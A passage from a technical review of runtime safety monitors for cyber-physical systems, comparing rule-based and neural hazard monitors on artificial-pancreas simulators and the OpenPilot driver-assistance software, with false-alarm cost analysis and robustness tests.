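Elementary probability already gives a rough bound from similar ingredients. Let $N$ be the expected number of dangerous situations during the period. Let $m$ be the share that the monitor misses, $\ell$ the share in which the alarm comes too late, and $r$ the share in which the fallback fails despite a timely alarm. If $F$ is the expected number of false alarms and $s$ the chance that one of them causes an accident, then

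$$P(\text{failure}) \le N\,(m + \ell + r) + F\,s.$$

Suppose $N = 0.01$, $m = 2\%$, $\ell = 5\%$, $r = 1\%$, $F = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1\%$. The first term is 0.08% and the second is 0.05%, so the risk is at most 0.13%. Most of the first term comes from late alarms, so a faster monitor would help more than one with fewer misses. A lower threshold that halved the misses but doubled the false alarms would raise the bound to 0.17%. False alarms can be dangerous, for example when a car brakes hard in front of a lorry for no reason.

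### How fallback cost limits false alarms

Even a harmless fallback takes time or wastes work. If a share $p$ of runs is dangerous, the monitor detects a share $d$ of them, each detection saves $S$ on average and each false alarm costs $C_F$, the monitor pays for itself only if its false-alarm rate stays below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C_F}.$$

This limit is 9.7% for the monitor that detects 98% of dangerous runs, when one run in 1,000 is dangerous and the cost ratio is 99. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate is 1%, well below the limit.

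Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive such a limit for simulated robots that stop and start over after an alarm. They measure losses in resets and count the time of a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset. On one set of tasks, 13.7% of runs failed, and the progress monitor detected 88% of the failures. Its alarms came 87 steps before the time limit on average, so each detected failure saved about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm lost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start a new attempt that might fail too. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures, which put the tolerable false-alarm rate at 1.0%.

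The team set the threshold for a rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. A monitor modelled on SAFE had the same target and reached 26.5%. No monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening on the two main sets of tasks. When the team instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test.

These results depend on the fallback and on what a failure costs. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Where the robot failed more often, the SAFE-style monitor did save money in three of six tests. Every failure in the experiments was a run that reached its time limit without breaking anything, but if a failure meant a crash, $S$ would be far larger, and so would the tolerable false-alarm rate.

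### Using alarms to repair the controller

Engineers can also use alarms as training data. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, AAAI 2025) describes a monitor that detects behaviour violating the safety requirement or the conditions of the controller's learned certificate. A learning algorithm adds these cases to the training data, retrains both the controller and the certificate, and repeats the process. The method doesn't require a model of the system.

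The method made neural controllers safer on two control tasks. It can't guarantee a correct controller, because the monitor detects only flaws that appear in the runs it observes.

An engineer can use the same monitor to collect data for retraining and to trigger the fallback, with a lower threshold for collecting data because false alarms there do less harm. A false alarm that stops a car may endanger the driver behind, while one that only saves a recording uses some storage and computing time.

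## Both kinds compared on an artificial pancreas and a driver-assistance system

Few experiments test both kinds of monitor on the same system with the same faults. *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) does so for insulin delivery and for car-following. It compares hand-written rules, neural networks, and two combinations of them: rules with thresholds fitted to data, and networks whose training takes the rules into account.

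### The two systems

An artificial pancreas delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or none. Every five minutes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a glucose level below 70 mg/dL, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little causes hyperglycaemia, a level above 180 mg/dL, which damages organs over time. Insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so the controller also estimates the insulin on board, which the pump has delivered but which has not yet acted.

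The second system is OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai. It keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance behind the car ahead.

In both systems, the monitor receives the sensor data and the controller's commands but has no access to the controller's internal workings. It checks whether the latest command is dangerous in the current situation, so it can raise an alarm long before glucose or distance reaches a limit.

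### From hazard analysis to rules

The rules come from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for commands that could cause harm. The analysts first list the accidents to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, such as "too much insulin". They next choose the variables that describe the situation, which for insulin are glucose, insulin on board and the rate at which each is changing. Then they go through the combinations of situation and command and mark those that could lead to a hazard. If glucose is either above or below target, glucose and insulin on board each have three possible trends, and there are four possible commands (increase, decrease, keep or stop insulin), there would be 72 combinations, few enough for a person to check.

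This produced 12 rules for insulin and six for driving. One insulin rule covers a situation in which glucose is above target and rising, while insulin on board is low and falling. A command to reduce insulin will then lead to a dangerous shortage. In STL, with $g$ for glucose, $g^*$ for its target and $i$ for insulin on board, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(g > g^* \wedge g' > 0 \wedge i < \beta_1 \wedge i' < 0 \wedge \mathit{reduce} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,\mathit{shortage}\big).$$

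The monitor raises an alarm as soon as all the conditions to the left of the arrow are true. The threshold $\beta_1$ has no value yet, because an expert may know that low insulin on board makes a reduction dangerous without knowing how low it has to be.

Anyone can look for gaps in rules like these. For example, none of the 12 covers an increase in insulin while glucose is below target but steady, unless glucose is also under a separate low limit. A similar gap in a neural network would be much harder to find.

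### Fitting the thresholds to faulty runs

The team fitted the thresholds to simulated runs in which a fault led to a hazard. For each dangerous moment, let $r$ be the margin by which the reading meets the rule's condition, which is $\beta_1 - i$ in the example. The fitting algorithm minimises the average of

$$e^{-r} + r - \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}$$

while keeping $r$ positive. This function is smallest at a margin of about 0.5. It is about 1.2 at $r = 2$ and 5.4 at $r = -2$, so leaving out a dangerous moment costs far more than setting the threshold a little too loosely.

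Suppose insulin on board was 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6 units at three moments when a reduction led to a hazard. The algorithm sets the threshold at about 1.9 units. A threshold of 5 units would also cover all three, but it would raise alarms at many harmless reductions. The algorithm uses no safe runs, so it doesn't count false alarms and keeps them rare only by setting the threshold close to the values seen in hazards.

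The choice of function affected the monitor's performance in a small test with 50 runs for one simulated patient. The resulting monitor had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.60 using thresholds from TeLEx, an earlier fitting method.

### Putting the rules into a network's training loss

The other combination uses the rules only during training. A network outputs a number $y$ between 0 and 1 for the danger of a command, and its loss becomes

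$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + w\,|y - R|,$$

where $R$ is 1 if any rule flags the command and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets how much the rules count. If a rule flags a command and the network outputs 0.2, the extra penalty is $0.8w$. The finished network runs without the rules and takes no longer than an ordinary one.

The effect is largest where the data are ambiguous. With the cross-entropy loss and 30 dangerous cases among 100 identical inputs, setting $w = 1$ raises the best output from 0.3 to $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ if a rule flags the input and lowers it to $1 - \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.16$ if none does. If all 100 inputs were safe, the best output would be 0 whether or not a rule flagged them. The rules can therefore settle unclear cases, but where they are wrong, they push the network towards the same mistakes. The output also no longer estimates the probability of danger, so an engineer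 can't compare it directly with a threshold calculated from costs.

### The simulated faults

The team used two pancreas simulators. Glucosym contains models of 10 real patients, and the team ran it with OpenAPS, open-source control software that some patients use. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the second simulator, UVA-Padova, for testing before clinical trials. The team ran it with a simpler controller and 10 virtual patients. Each pancreas run simulated 12.5 hours overnight without food or exercise. Each driving run lasted 30 seconds, and the car ahead either kept its speed, accelerated, slowed down or stopped.

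In every run, the team injected one temporary fault into the controller, for example by freezing a value, setting it to its maximum or adding an error. The team did 8,820 runs on each pancreas simulator and 4,800 with OpenPilot. Between 34% and 40% of the runs on each system led to a hazard. Across the 10 Glucosym patients, the same faults led to a hazard in anywhere from 6.7% to 92.4% of runs.

To label hazards, the team used a medical risk score:

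$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\,\big(1.509\,[(\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381]\big)^2.$$

The glucose risk is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and roughly 7.7 at both 70 and 180. An hour counts as hazardous if the risk is still increasing and either the average low-glucose risk is above 5 or the average high-glucose risk is above 9. A steady level of 77 mg/dL would give a low-glucose risk of 5. In the driving runs, a hazard was a collision with the car ahead, or a complete stop more than 100 metres behind it.

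### Results per sample

The table gives the missed detections and F1 for each monitor, counted per sample with a tolerance window before each hazard. The guideline monitor checks general medical limits, and the model-predictive monitor uses equations for the patient or car to predict the effect of a command. The feedforward network receives averages of recent data, while the recurrent network processes the data as a sequence.

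| Monitor | Glucosym: missed | Glucosym: F1 | UVA-Padova: missed | UVA-Padova: F1 | OpenPilot: missed | OpenPilot: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rules | 2% | 0.96 | 3% | 0.97 | 5% | 0.97 |
| Unfitted rules | 30% | 0.81 | 4% | 0.89 | 12% | 0.66 |
| Medical guideline | 32% | 0.72 | under 1% | 0.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Model-predictive monitor | 34% | 0.71 | 2% | 0.96 | 90% | 0.17 |
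| Feedforward network | 7% | 0.89 | 56% | 0.71 | 11% | 0.93 |
| Recurrent network | 6% | 0.81 | 6% | 0.95 | under 1% | 0.99 |
| Feedforward network, rules in loss | 5% | 0.91 | 27% | 0.82 | 19% | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, rules in loss | 23% | 0.86 | 17% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.95 |

The fitted rules had the highest F1 on both pancreas simulators, and the ordinary recurrent network had the highest on OpenPilot. The unfitted rules used the same logic as the fitted ones but did much worse. On OpenPilot, they raised false alarms on 29% of safe samples, compared with under 1% for the fitted rules. The hazard analysis produced useful conditions, but the numbers in them had to come from data.

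Those data had to include failures. When the team fitted the insulin thresholds to runs without injected faults, the rules missed 27% of dangerous samples, compared with 2% when the runs included faults. Thresholds fitted to one group of patients and tested on others missed 8% of dangerous samples and raised false alarms on 8% of safe ones. Thresholds fitted to each patient's own faulty runs missed almost no dangerous samples. Nobody can inject faults into a real patient's pump to collect such runs, so this approach requires an accurate simulation of each patient.

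Adding rules to the training loss had mixed effects. It improved the feedforward network on both pancreas simulators but made it worse on OpenPilot, and it improved the recurrent network's F1 only on Glucosym. The loss used the unfitted rules, which may partly explain the mixed results. On Glucosym, those rules missed 30% of dangerous samples, and the recurrent network's misses rose from 6% to 23%. But its misses also rose on UVA-Padova, from 6% to 17%, even though the unfitted rules missed only 4% there. An obvious next test is to use the fitted rules in the loss.

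### Whole runs, warning time and prevention

The ranking changes when the team splits each run at the start of the fault and scores each part as a single case. The recurrent network with rules in its loss then has the highest F1 on both pancreas simulators, at 0.87 on Glucosym and 0.92 on UVA-Padova, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 for the fitted rules. On OpenPilot, the fitted rules and the ordinary recurrent network tie at 0.93.

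On Glucosym, the network and the fitted rules scored almost the same but made very different errors. The network missed 15% of dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 3% of safe ones, while the fitted rules missed 1% and raised false alarms in 10%. If these rates held for real nights and one night in 100 were dangerous, the network would raise about seven fewer false alarms per 100 nights than the fitted rules but miss 0.14 more hazards. The fitted rules would then be the better choice if a missed hazard were more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

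The fitted rules gave an average of about 100 minutes' warning for the artificial pancreas and 2 to 3 seconds for the driver-assistance system, OpenPilot. On OpenPilot, the model-predictive monitor's alarms came, on average, after the hazard had begun. The team trained a network to estimate the time left before a hazard, with an average error of 45 minutes for the artificial pancreas and 0.12 seconds for OpenPilot. Ignoring alarms for hazards that the network predicted were far off cut the fitted rules' false-alarm rate by 44% to 62%. The published results don't include how many correct alarms this filter also removed.

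The earlier paper *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the alarms prevented harm. It connected four monitors to the same simple fallback, which stopped insulin when there was too much and added some when there was too little. With the fitted rules, the fallback prevented 54% of hazards, and false alarms caused eight new ones. The decision tree gave the longest warning, but with it the fallback prevented 40.3% of hazards and false alarms caused 227. With the feedforward network, the fallback prevented 39.0% and false alarms caused 177. With the model-predictive monitor, it prevented 4.3% and false alarms caused 123.

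Almost half the hazards therefore still occurred even with a nearly perfect monitor. One reason is that a pump can stop adding insulin but can't remove what is already in the body. The fallback also depends on which hazard is predicted, because the response to one makes the other worse. Each rule is written for a specific hazard, but the learned monitors had to be retrained to identify the hazard type, which raised their missed-detection rates by at least 14.3%.

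### Data from real patients

The 2023 study also used recordings from a clinical trial in which 168 people wore a commercial artificial pancreas for six months. The fitted rules reached an F1 score of 0.86, and the networks with rules in their loss function reached 0.85. Together they predicted 99.5% of the serious events in the data, such as glucose below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes. These results suggest that the method works outside a simulator, but Zhou and colleagues report no scores on these data for unfitted rules or ordinary networks, so the results don't show which kind of monitor is better.

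Another test on patient data had much worse results. *An Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Network Architecture for Predictive Insulin Delivery* (2026) selected 426 stretches of data in which the current glucose reading was above 70 mg/dL but a clinician had confirmed a hypoglycaemic event. A standard threshold rule caught 16.7% of them and a trained network caught 9.2%, even though the data came from patients in the training set. The paper attributes the network's result to how rare such events were in the training data, at 0.8%. The threshold rule was much simpler than the 12 fitted rules, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that both kinds of monitor can miss most of the cases where an early warning would be most useful.

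### What the design favours

The same generator produced the faults for training and testing. For each patient, the 882 runs combined nine choices of start time and duration, seven starting glucose levels and 14 fault values. The team tested on runs held out from training, but the training data probably included runs that differed from a held-out run only in the starting glucose. This similarity helps the fitted rules as well as the networks, and a new type of fault could reduce the scores of both.

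The networks seem to depend more than the rules on the training conditions. In the 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues trained monitors on runs with injected faults and tested them on runs without any. The F1 of the learned monitors fell by at least 48.9%, while the F1 of the fitted rules fell by 3.9%. This difference is better evidence for the rules than their small lead on the original faults.

The study's headline result, a 4.7-fold increase in F1, compares the fitted rules (0.97) with the model-predictive monitor (0.17) on OpenPilot. That monitor raised an alarm when it predicted braking harder than 3 m/s² for at least a second. If a fault makes the car accelerate or stops it from braking, this condition may be met very late or never. The fitted rules scored slightly lower than the ordinary recurrent network.

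Baseline scores also depended heavily on details. On UVA-Padova, the guideline monitor raised false alarms on 99% of safe samples in the 2021 paper and on 7% in the 2023 one. The earlier paper's main result, a 1.4-fold increase in F1, came from the comparison with this monitor. The labels also put the model-predictive monitor for insulin at a disadvantage. It raised an alarm only when it predicted a glucose level below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, but a falling level could be labeled hazardous before it reached 70.

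All the main tests assume that the monitor receives correct sensor data. If a fault changes the glucose reading itself, both the controller and the monitor can be wrong in the same way. The team suggests adding separate sensor checks, but the scores in the table don't include the errors those checks would make.

The team also tested whether the rules cover enough situations by simulating an attacker who knew every rule and threshold and interfered only when no rule's conditions held. These attacks caused no hazards. The fitted thresholds for following distance on OpenPilot were between two and three seconds of driving. When the team lowered them to less than one second, some attacks caused hazards without an alarm. The results support the rules for these simulators and types of interference, but the rules could still fail to cover a danger that never arose in the tests.

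### Noise and small perturbations

*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tested how small input changes affect monitors on the same two pancreas simulators. With unchanged inputs, a monitor based only on rules had an F1 of 0.73 on Glucosym and 0.56 on UVA-Padova, while the recurrent network scored 0.93 and 0.95.

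With random noise in the sensor data, the recurrent network's F1 on Glucosym fell by 36.8% and the feedforward network's by 9.1%. On UVA-Padova, the feedforward network's F1 rose. The noise triggered many extra alarms, which raised the network's low detection rate but made its alarms less reliable, so a higher F1 under noise does not prove robustness.

Small changes chosen to mislead the networks generally did more harm than random noise. In one example, an almost invisible change switched the verdict from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with more than 99.9% confidence. The recurrent network was more sensitive than the feedforward one.

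When the training loss included rules, noise altered up to 22.2% fewer of the networks' verdicts on average, and the deliberate changes altered up to 54.2% fewer. The recurrent network trained with the rules had the highest F1 under deliberate changes on both simulators, although it scored lower than the ordinary version without them. An engineer may accept the lower score if the sensors are noisy.

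The team tested the rule-only monitor only on clean data, so the experiment doesn't show that rules withstand noise better than networks. Noise can also mislead rules. Many of the insulin rules depend on whether glucose is rising or falling, and if the true level drops from 101 to 100 mg/dL, an error of 2 mg/dL is enough to make the drop look like a rise.

### Later systems for insulin delivery

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, combines learned predictions with a better fallback. It trains a network to predict glucose up to two hours ahead and penalises the network for predicting changes faster than the body allows. When the network predicts a hazard, a planning algorithm finds a gradual path back to the target range, and a second network calculates the doses. The design uses expert knowledge of how glucose can change as well as rules about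 dangerous commands.

The short-range predictor, which looks half an hour ahead, missed no hazardous runs on either simulator and raised false alarms in 0.3% and 1.2% of safe runs. The same network without the added knowledge missed 0.8% and 4.5% of hazardous runs. The team then repeated 6,545 hazardous runs with the complete system, which prevented 92.8% of the hazards. A rules-only system prevented 50.9%, and the same pipeline without expert knowledge prevented 52.7%.

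Another purely data-driven system prevented 85.4%, but it intervened in 96.9% of the safe runs and caused new hazards in 21.3% of them. *KnowSafe* intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% and caused no new hazards. When the sensor data was manipulated and a separate detector was used to detect the manipulation, *KnowSafe*'s success rate fell from 92.8% to 88.7%. The differences between these systems reflect both prediction and intervention, so they don't show how much the monitor alone contributes.

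A different combination applies the formula to a network's predictions. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) run a network 30 times with different connections switched off at random, which gives a range of likely glucose values for each moment in the next half hour. The monitor calculates the robustness of an STL formula at both ends of the range. If the predicted range is 60 to 80 mg/dL at one moment and 40 to 65 at a later one, the margins above 70 run from −10 to 10 and from −30 to −5. The robustness of "always above 70" over both moments is therefore between −30 and −5, so the rule fails even at the top of the predicted range.

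The team compared this with an ordinary STL monitor that used only the average prediction. For simulated adults, the average warning was 23.0 minutes instead of 1.2, and F1 was 0.93 instead of 0.54. For adolescents, whose glucose varied more, the average warning was 23.1 minutes instead of 9.2, but F1 was lower, at 0.71 instead of 0.78. F1 here measures how well the monitor recognises safe stretches, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table. When the controller adjusted its doses to the monitor's output, all three age groups spent more time in the safe range. For children, this time rose from 63.6% to 74.8%. The number of hazards fell significantly only for adults.

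The choice of formula also matters, because some clinical targets limit the total time glucose is low and can allow a brief dip. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for cumulative time. One of its formulas allows glucose below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of a day, or about 58 minutes in total, whereas "always above 70" fails at the first low reading.

The insulin controllers in the group's experiments were conventional programs, and the injected faults imitated broken or hacked software. A learned controller can also choose a bad dose when its software works as designed but the situation differs from its training data. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes an insulin controller trained by trial and error, with a safety filter that made glucose control safer and more stable. Running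 the fitted rules and the networks on such a controller's mistakes would test monitors for learned controllers more directly.
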